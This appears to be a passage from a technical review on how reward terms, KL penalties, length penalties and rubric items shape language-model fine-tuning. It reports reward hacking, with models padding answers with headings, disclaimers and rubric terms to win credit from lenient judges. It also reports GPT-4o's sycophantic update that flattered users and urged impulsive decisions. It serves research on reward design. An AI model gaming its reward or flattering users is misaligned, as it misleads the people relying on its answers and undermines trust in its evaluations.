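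The formula for the best policy suggests that whether a KL penalty blocks a new behaviour depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the starting model answers immediately 1% of the time. To raise that to 50%, answering immediately has to earn 0.23 more reward than the alternative at β = 0.05, and 0.046 more at β = 0.01. A penalty of ordinary strength would therefore block a new behaviour only if its reward advantage were small.

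*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) trains models to choose among several styles of reasoning. Removing the KL penalty from this training raised the average score on mathematics and science tests by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that the penalty constrains the updates too much.

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, with and without the KL penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher at most steps on MathVista, a visual mathematics test. Later its score began to fall, while the score of the model trained with the penalty kept rising. (The paper's sentence on this names the same run twice, but its explanation makes clear which one declined.) The model trained without the penalty also did worse on general benchmarks,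 and its results varied more during training. Hong and colleagues attribute both problems to forgetting.

If training had stopped early, a leave-one-out comparison on MathVista alone would therefore have favoured removing the KL penalty. According to the theory, the penalty preserves everything the starting model does, so its effect should show up in tests of other skills.

*Where to Look* (2026) varied the KL weight β in training models to move through a scene until they reach a given viewpoint. The starting model had learned from example solutions, and further training with GRPO made it worse.

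| Training | Success | F-stop (stopping errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

Weakening the KL penalty made both measures worse. The reward appears to have caused the damage, and the penalty limited it. The result doesn't show that the penalty produced the ability to find the viewpoint, because an infinitely strong penalty would only preserve the starting model, which did best. Two values of β, both worse than no training, are more informative than one run without the penalty because they show the damage growing as the constraint loosens.

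Training can also make a model's outputs less varied. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trains models to prove theorems and measures how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. Ordinary GRPO lowered this figure. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.1 stopped the decline but brought no substantial gain over the starting model. The penalty preserved the variety of the model's proofs, but the paper reports that the updates still failed to raise the probability of correct proofs that the model rated as unlikely.

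β doesn't mean the same thing in all of these papers, because only some of them make the KL penalty part of the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's usual penalty treats each token separately. If an early token commits a response to an unusual style, GRPO penalizes that token only for its own change in probability. When the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO-style training, the early token's advantage also reflects the penalties on the unusual text that follows. The same β of 0.05 can therefore restrain a trait that depends on an early choice, such as the language of the reasoning, differently in the two settings.

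Hong and colleagues let β vary with the problem. For a correct answer, their method multiplies β by 1 − e^(e(d − 1)), where d is the share of rollouts for that problem that were wrong. A correct answer gets about 91% of the usual KL penalty if one rollout in eight is wrong, and about 29% if seven in eight are wrong. Their final model improved on both general benchmarks they tested, from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU. Training also included a length penalty, so the variable β may not be the only cause of these gains.

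### How the weight of a length penalty works

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token:

R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the length, and λ is the weight. A longer response is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ per extra token.

Mistral found that Magistral's reward rose with the logarithm of output length, so we can calculate how the best length depends on the weight λ of a length penalty. If each doubling of length adds 5 percentage points of accuracy and λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, the best length is about 7,200 tokens. The table gives the best length at other weights, and compares a penalty on the square root of length, scaled to give the same best length at a relative weight of 1.

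| Relative weight | Best length, penalty on length | Best length, penalty on square root |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,800 | 450 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 0.5 | 14,400 | 28,900 |

Doubling the weight of the ordinary length penalty halves the length and lowers accuracy by 5 points. Doubling the weight of the square-root penalty cuts the length to a quarter and lowers accuracy by 10 points. The advantage of the square-root penalty is that it lets the model reason longer on hard problems. If extra reasoning helps twice as much on one problem, the effect on length is the same as halving the weight, so the best length for that problem doubles under the ordinary penalty and quadruples under the square-root penalty.

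The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes a "powered" penalty designed to be lenient on long responses. According to the calculation, such a penalty also makes length more sensitive to λ, so results at one weight are less useful for predicting results at the next. The logarithmic rule can't hold at every length either. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, performance stopped improving as the penalty weakened, although responses kept getting longer.

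The survey also describes methods that change how to interpret a sweep. Su and Cardie adjust λ during training according to the model's accuracy. The weight then depends on how training goes, as it does with a KL controller, so removing another reward term would also change the length penalty if it affected accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck instead put a target length in the prompt and reward the model for staying brief while meeting it. One trained model can then produce responses at many lengths, so researchers can see how accuracy depends on length without training a model for each one. However, this doesn't show how a model would respond to a different λ.

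GRPO itself can affect length. It averages the update over a response's tokens, so with the same advantage, each token in a long response gets a smaller update than each token in a short one. Hong and colleagues argue that this does too little to discourage long wrong answers. In their runs, wrong answers were always longer than correct ones, and the gap grew during training. A model can therefore become wordier even when no reward term favours length, so a sweep of λ measures the penalty's effect on top of this drift.

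Their correction multiplies the negative advantage of a wrong answer by

2 − μ^(M − L)

where M is the average length of correct responses, L is the length of the wrong answer, and μ is slightly above 1. It applies only if L is greater than M. With μ = 1.002, a wrong answer 500 tokens over the average would have its advantage multiplied by 1.63. The factor never exceeds 2, so it can't fully offset the averaging when a wrong answer is more than twice as long as the correct ones.

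Shortening a response can make it harder to read as well as less accurate. A model can save tokens by dropping unnecessary steps or by dropping articles, verbs and explanations, and a correctness term doesn't distinguish between the two. The over-optimised summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, written for a task with a 48-token limit, read like telegrams but still convey the gist. They are only suggestive about reasoning, because they are summaries produced with a faulty reward model. But they show that a text can keep most of its content and become unpleasant to read, so a sweep of λ should include readers' ratings as well as accuracy.

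### Two weights at once

The best weight for one term can depend on the others. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) found that the point at which a component of a composite reward is over-optimised depends on its correlation with the other components.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two terms have normally distributed scores under the starting model, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With β = 1, the best policy's average score on the first term is w₁ + ρw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the terms' weights and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Suppose also that w₂ is fixed at 1 and the first term becomes unreliable when its average reaches 2.

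| Correlation ρ | w₁ at which the first term reaches 2 | Average of the second term there |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

If the terms are positively correlated, optimising the second also raises the first, so the first becomes unreliable at a lower weight. If they are negatively correlated, the second term's score ends up below where it started, even though its weight is positive. A researcher who swept w₁ with the second term removed would put the limit at 2 in all three cases.

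Moskovitz and colleagues' method, Constrained PPO, searches for the point where each proxy becomes over-optimised and then keeps the reward below it. When Dai, Chen and colleagues tested it with a single reward model, the proxy score stayed near its limit but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify over-optimisation. Similarly, the last column of the table shows that policies with the same score on one term can differ in everything else.

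In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues varied the balance between two reward terms. They trained one reward model for helpfulness, R, and another for harm, C. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the reward R − νC, once for each of seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model with the starting model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

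With the weight on harm fixed at 0.01 or 0.5, the model over-optimised helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at 5, 10 and 100 it did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the researchers' own method, which raises the weight when the model's average harm score exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise.

Changing ν from 1 to 100 makes the total reward much larger. Unless the code rescales the reward, a KL penalty with the same β becomes relatively much weaker, so the sweep changes both the balance between the terms and how far the model moves. Using (1 − w)R − wC, with w between 0 and 1, would reduce this problem.

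In theory, if the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy under a limit on average harm is also the best policy for some fixed weight ν, so a moving weight should have no advantage at the optimum. Its advantage in practice could come from the path of training, or the seven fixed values may have missed a better one, perhaps between 1 and 2. A finer sweep in that range would distinguish the two explanations.

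### Sweeps without retraining

Testing every combination of ten values for each of two weights takes 100 training runs, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Ramé and colleagues (2023) proposed training one model on each reward and averaging the models' parameters in various proportions. Others, including Shi and colleagues, mix the models' predictions during text generation.

The formula for the best policy shows why this could work. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for two rewards at the same β, then

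π₁(y|x)^w · π₂(y|x)^(1 − w), rescaled to sum to 1,

is exactly the best policy for the reward wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂. Adding the reference policy to the product covers weights that don't sum to 1, so two training runs would be enough for the entire grid.

Mixing one token at a time is no longer exact. Suppose two models both begin half their answers with prose and half with a list. After a prose opening they agree on what comes next, but after a list opening one chooses a certain continuation 90% of the time and the other 10%. With equal weights, the exact formula gives prose openings 62.5% of the time because it accounts for the later disagreement, while token-by-token mixing ignores it and gives 50%. Both this error and the usual GRPO penalty affect traits that depend on an early choice.

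Averaging parameters adds another approximation. It would give the same result as mixing predictions token by token if a model's scores for the next token, before conversion to probabilities, were proportional to its parameters, which is roughly true only for small changes around a common starting model. This may be why Shi and colleagues got more reward by mixing predictions than by averaging parameters.

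A larger problem is that real training may not reach the policy in the formula. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of a length term under GRPO. The share of responses over the limit was 85.6% before training and 2.1% after training with a length weight of 1. If the other term doesn't affect length, the formula implies that the log-odds of exceeding the limit change linearly with the length weight. This predicts 26% at a weight of 0.5 and 59% at 0.25, but the models trained at those weights gave 2.3% and 4.9%.

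The interpolation predicts a gradual response, while training removed nearly all the long answers at every weight tested. Interpolation takes less compute than training and can suggest which weights to test, but at least one real run at an intermediate weight is needed to check its prediction.

Mixing models' predictions as a substitute for training on the combined reward also depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy for each reward produces only the top-scoring responses. If two models each put all their probability on a different response, the product of their probabilities is zero for every response, so no choice of w gives a usable mixture. Models whose training stops earlier still give some probability to the same responses, but their mixture is not guaranteed to match a model trained on the combined reward.

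## Experiments on rubric items

The composite rewards in most of these experiments had between two and seven terms. A rubric reward can have dozens, and most of them change from one prompt to the next. The judge model marks each item as satisfied or not, and the reward is

R(x, y) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where K is the number of items, wₖ is the weight of item k, and sₖ is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. This is the weighted share of satisfied items. Some rubrics also contain items with negative weights, for things that a good response avoids.

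### Too many items to remove one by one

The medical training rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have 8 to 67 items each, about 30 on average. The paper's science data has 29,418 prompts with about 27 items each, or nearly 800,000 items in total. Removing one item from one prompt would hardly change the trained model, so removing larger groups of items is more practical. Some items are generic templates, such as "uses clear language", that recur across many prompts, and a researcher could remove one template everywhere. A researcher could also remove items by category. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model label each item as Essential (critical facts and safety checks), Important (key reasoning), Optional (style or extra depth) or Pitfall (common mistakes), which would make it possible to remove every Optional item at once.

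Under GRPO, an item with the same verdict for every rollout cancels out, so removing it or tripling its weight leaves the update unchanged. *RuACT* (2026) reports how often this happened while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Across 122,768 prompt-item pairs, no rollout satisfied the item for 25% of them, and every rollout satisfied it for 36%.

An item that every rollout satisfies may still have caused the trait. It could have taught the model a habit early in training and stopped mattering only because the model had learned it. Removing the item at that point would cause no immediate change, but removing it from the start might prevent the habit.

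### Removing a random share of the items

Each time a prompt appears in training, Yang and colleagues' code randomly picks a share f of the prompt's rubric items to ignore and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All 16 rollouts for the prompt lose the same items, because GRPO would otherwise compare responses scored on different criteria.

GPT-4o-mini graded the rollouts during training. Every 20 steps, it also graded answers to test prompts, which gave a proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, which gave a gold score. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, too much to grade every rollout.

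With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold and proxy scores both rose at first on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the research questions in ResearchQA, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount couldn't produce this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to the science prompts reached the length limit.

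The table shows the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun.

| Model | Test | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

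Dropping about half the items raised the 8B model's score late in training by 2.0 points on the medical test (from unrounded figures) and 7.0 on the science test. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. Scores on the full training rubric stayed about the same, which suggests the method didn't simply slow learning.

Before normalisation, dropout multiplies every item's average contribution to the advantage by the same factor, 1 − f, so it doesn't favour any item. It also adds noise, and for leads of the same size, it adds more when the lead comes from fewer items. Suppose two rollouts are both 4 points ahead of their group's average on the full rubric, one because of a single item and the other because of eight items worth half a point each. If the code drops each item with probability one half, both rollouts lead by 2 points on average. But the first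 is always either 4 points ahead or level, while the second's lead is usually within about 0.7 points of that average. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one item, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that part of the late decline depends on scoring the same items at every step. It doesn't identify which items the model was exploiting, because each was still in the reward about half the time. Breaking the gold score down by type of test item doesn't identify them either. At 8B, the model trained with half its items dropped satisfied 44.0% of the test items for attention to context, compared with 31.3% for the full rubric, while the share for communication barely changed. These figures show which qualities the fixed rubric damaged, but the test items differ from the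 training items, and any training item could have caused the damage.

The code randomly selects which templates to reward on each prompt at each step, which could in principle provide evidence about the templates' effects. But every prompt updates the same network, so the effect of one template would spread to prompts where the code had dropped it. Dropping one template for an entire run would be a cleaner test, but none of these runs did that.

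The medical gains are also uncertain. Almost every figure comes from one training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half its rubric items dropped. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, which is no better than the full rubric's 23.2. The 3.1-point difference between the runs is larger than every medical gain in the table. It is also larger than any difference they found when they varied the share of items dropped on the 8B medical model, where dropping 20% to 50% gained 0.4 to 2.0 points and dropping 60% lost 0.5. The 8B science gains are about twice as large and look more dependable.

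### When several items ask for the same thing

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. One medical rubric has 16 items for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation). Two require the usual age range and the peak ages, a third requires the condition's medical name, and a fourth requires using each of two synonyms for it at least twice. Yang and colleagues treat these four as one group.

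If r items repeat the same requirement and the code drops each item independently with probability f, it removes the requirement entirely with probability fʳ. With four such items and f = 0.5, that is about 6%, or slightly under 4% if the code instead drops exactly 8 of 16 items. The rest of the time, at least one copy still rewards the behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary ablation. Suppose a rubric has five items, each with weight 1. Across four rollouts, four of the items always receive the same verdicts, (1, 1, 0, 0), and the fifth, which is unrelated, receives (1, 0, 1, 0). Under GRPO, satisfying the repeated requirement adds 0.97 to a rollout's advantage. Removing one copy lowers this to 0.95, and removing all four lowers it to zero. If the unrelated item had the same verdict for every rollout, removing one copy would change nothing. A researcher who removed the copies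 one at a time would conclude that none of the four matters, although together they determine almost the entire update.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested block dropout, which drops or keeps groups of similar items together during training. Before training, an embedding model compares the wording of the items in each rubric, and the code groups those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. On stored science responses, they found that dropping half the items independently removed only about 20% of the variance in the reward, because the remaining items carried much of the same information. They estimate that dropping groups removes about 30% of the variance.

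At the same nominal share of 50%, block dropout scored higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, on the 4B medical model, compares the second run of each method. In the first runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The consistent gains in the other five combinations are more persuasive than any single gain. Independent dropout did worse at 60% than at 50% on the medical data, so the improvement may come from which items are removed together rather than from removing a larger share of the reward.

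### Changing the weights of groups of items

Removing or reweighting a category is closer to a conventional ablation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics of 20 to 30 items and measured two outcomes on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on rubrics written for each question, the kind of score that training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and training never used, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Its agreement score on a set of physician-labelled examples was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

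Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made responses about four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers then changed the weights of four groups of items at once. They tripled the weight of critical items (13.5% of all items), set the weights of formatting items (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and gave items about needless tests (2.6%) a weight of −1. They also tried changes that did not affect the weights. Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

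| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same items in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| One appropriateness item added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

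Changing the weights had almost no effect. If the items had started with equal weights, the critical items' share of the positive weight would have risen from 13.5% to about 38%, yet appropriateness stayed within the variation between runs. Removing the formatting and duplicate items didn't shorten the responses either. Formatting items alone therefore probably didn't produce the long answers, although the four changes could have offset each other.

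The paper's explanation is that a weighted sum lets easy items compensate for missed critical ones. A reminder to drink water is easier to write than a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the reward for the reminder can make up for the reward lost on the decision. Inactive items, which get the same verdict on every rollout, may also contribute. For example, if no rollout makes the right decision, tripling the weight of the critical item has no effect.

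Other experiments with item weights found small effects too. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of models that use tools, compared fixed weights for the parts of a rubric with weights that the judge chose for each task. Fixed weights improved safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which a prompt's rollouts differ most. Their version, which lacked two features of the original method, scored 1.2 points below the unmodified rubric in a single run.

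### Changing how the items combine

Grouping the items without changing their wording, so that a group earned its weight only if the response satisfied every item in it, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list raised it slightly further. An ablation that removed items but still summed the rest would have missed this, as with the combining rules that Asgari and colleagues studied.

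The paper's own method, ProRubric, also has a model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, and removing the failure conditions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. The reward still sums over the groups, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model.

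The result depends on the subject. In dialogue, one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, where items check derivations as well as mentions, grouping the original items or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In creative and other writing, the ordinary sum raised appropriateness instead of lowering it.

The researchers also estimated, before any training, which habits the reward favoured. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming something from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points under the ordinary sum and lowered it by 0.3 under the grouped version. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, a change about as large as the 1.1-point gain from a harmless paraphrase. Testing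 edits this way takes far less compute than retraining and roughly estimates the gap in reward that the covariance rule uses. But it doesn't always predict the outcome of training. Adding unrequested material raised the score by 18.9 points in writing and 10.8 in science, yet appropriateness rose in writing and fell in science.

### Three strengths of the KL penalty

The same study swept the weight β of a KL penalty for both the ordinary sum and ProRubric.

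| β | Appropriateness, sum | Coverage, sum | Length, sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric | Coverage, ProRubric | Length, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

With the ordinary sum, a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated most of the gain in coverage, but the responses stayed long and inappropriate. At 0.04, the responses became almost as short as the untrained model's, and appropriateness largely recovered. Comparing β = 0 with 0.01 would suggest that the penalty doesn't affect length, while comparing it with 0.04 would suggest that the penalty controls length almost completely. With ProRubric, the sharp change came at a smaller penalty, between 0.005 and 0.01, so the penalty needed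 to prevent a behaviour depends on how the items are combined.

The paper concludes that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. At β = 0.04, coverage with the ordinary sum rose by 1.8 points, about a third of the gain without a penalty, while the loss in appropriateness was only a sixth of its size without one. The model may therefore still have learned something, but 1.8 points is not much more than the variation between runs.

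### Adding one item

The researchers also added the same item to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without lowering coverage.

This item had a much larger weight than the others. Its weight equalled the total weight of the original rubric divided by the number of groups in ProRubric (two to five), so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. Removing it would show a large effect, partly because of its weight.

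The item also didn't measure exactly what its wording described. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted each answer's key sentence. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the unmet verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52.0% of them unwarranted. The item seems to have discouraged added material more than it encouraged good decisions. It did affect the trained model, but its "appropriateness" label is not enough reason to attribute that effect to appropriateness.

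### Judge errors and missing items

Suppose a model starts ending every answer with a page of disclaimers, and removing a rubric item that asks for safety advice makes them disappear. The judge may have wrongly accepted vague disclaimers as safety advice, or it may have judged the item correctly while no other item penalised padding. Removing the item would have the same effect in both cases, but a better judge would fix only the first problem.

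Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes by keeping the rubrics fixed and changing the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of individual medical rubric items, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

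The researchers measured judge error as the share, by weight, of newly credited items that all three panel models rejected. An item was newly credited if the training judge credited it at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made similar kinds of error. In about a third of the wrongly credited items, the response met only some of several requirements. In another third, the judge inferred something that the response had not stated. In the rest, it accepted a related concept or the general topic in place of the specific claim.

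A panel of frontier models compared the trained and untrained models' responses with and without the rubric, to find out what the rubric omitted. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The same panel graded both comparisons, so judge error can't explain most of the reversal.

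With the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Both causes therefore contributed to the fall in the runs with the weak judge, and an experiment that only removed items could not have separated their effects. Each figure comes from one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on "presence items", which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on items that check correctness or require something to be absent. During training, the share of presence items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This suggests that presence items encouraged longer responses, but the evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers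 list reweighting these categories as a next step.

The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly test Mahmoud and colleagues' account. Reweighting existing items didn't help, but adding an item for a missing quality did, as the account predicts. Grouping the items without changing them also helped, which missing items alone don't explain.

The difference between the two causes may also explain why the studies differ on when training starts to go wrong. Yang and colleagues' gold score rose until about step 240, while appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A stronger judge applying a detailed rubric can detect false credit but still rewards added content, whereas the physicians' criteria penalise a response that makes its main advice hard to find. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different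 models and training data.

### One undeserved award

Researchers can test for judge errors one rubric item at a time, without retraining. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies cases in which a judge credits an item although the response lacks the required information or action. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The response mentioned only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it full credit.

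The experiment used 1,000 training responses that the judge had marked as satisfying a rubric item. A stronger model made two edited versions of each response, one without the content that the item required and one without generic statements that didn't count towards it. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
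| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column is the control, because any edit can change a verdict. Relative to the control, deleting the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. So if removing such an item changes a trait, the item's wording may be a poor guide to what the model had learned from it.

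Fan and Yoon also report that removing one undeserved award from a recorded group of rollouts can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. In a small example, the judge awards four rollouts 6, 5, 5 and 7 of ten equally weighted items. The first has an advantage of +0.30, so the update makes it more likely. If one of its six awards was undeserved, the correct counts are 5, 5, 5 and 7, and its advantage is −0.58, so the update should have made it less likely.

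Recomputing advantages in this way is a form of ablation that takes little compute. A researcher can delete any item from the stored verdicts and count how many responses' advantages change sign. This count measures the item's influence on one set of updates, but the item's effect on a trait depends on how those changes accumulate over training.

An item's effect can also change during training. Fan and Yoon's method rewrites items and adjusts their weights as training proceeds, in response to the model's errors. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.83 to 13.02. When they retrained the model from the start with the final rubric, it scored only 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. With one run of each, the difference between 9.04 and 10.56 could be noise. The much larger gap between 9.04 and 13.02 suggests that the final rubric's items were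 useful mainly to a model that had already trained on the earlier versions, so removing items from only the final rubric could misrepresent what they contributed.

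## Developers' reports on traits in deployed models

Most of the controlled experiments used small models and rewards simple enough to separate into their terms. Companies that serve models to the public train with more reward terms, change several things at once, and often look for a cause only after users have noticed a trait. OpenAI has published two such investigations in some detail, one on flattery and one on frequent mentions of goblins.

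### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together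 these changes weakened its main reward term, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". It published no ablation, no weights and no measured rate of flattery for any version of the model. Apart from the edit to the system prompt, the only intervention it reports is the rollback, which reversed every change in the update. The rollback is evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

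The claim about user feedback is plausible, since the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement with a mistaken user on many prompts. The claim that the main term lost influence is harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain how this happened. If the reward is a plain sum with fixed weights, the main term can't lose influence under the formula for the best policy, because each term adds its own amount to a response's log-probability regardless of the others. In that case, a new term can outweigh the old one only by rewarding flattery itself.

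In real training, a new term can also dilute an old one. Under GRPO, adding an uncorrelated term with the same variance as the main term cuts the main term's contribution to the update by 29%. Keeping the weights summing to 1 would also dilute the main term. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm or weights it used.

If the thumbs term rewarded flattery, OpenAI would need to lower its weight or clean up the feedback, but if it only diluted the main term, raising the main term's weight would be enough. Training with shuffled thumbs scores could distinguish these explanations. The shuffled term would still dilute the main one but could no longer favour agreeable answers, so any remaining flattery would come from dilution or the other changes.

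### What a two-by-two test would have added

Changes that look harmless separately and cause trouble together suggest an interaction, but they don't require one. Suppose the old training produced flattery in 2% of responses, and the thumbs reward and the rest of the update each add 1.5 to its log-odds. These invented figures give the following rates:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
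|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs reward | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| With the thumbs reward | 8.4% | 29.1% |

Each change alone raises flattery by 6.4 points, which a team could miss or accept, while both together raise it by 27.1 points. That is 14.3 points more than the sum of the separate increases, but the interaction is zero in log-odds, so the effects add on that scale. If the thumbs reward had also removed a check that kept the other changes harmless, the rate with both changes would be higher than 29.1%. OpenAI's account fits both cases, and measuring the four rates would show which one occurred.

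OpenAI writes that it tests many adjustments independently and then combines them into one model, so it probably had versions of its sycophantic update with only a single change. However, none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off.

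Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models. Testing each change alone and then all three together leaves out the three pairs, so it can't show which pair is responsible for a problem. Even so, scoring the single-change models for flattery would have taken far less compute than training new ones. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

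OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had checked the model for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly familiar with them, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The increases didn't look alarming, and the company found the source only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

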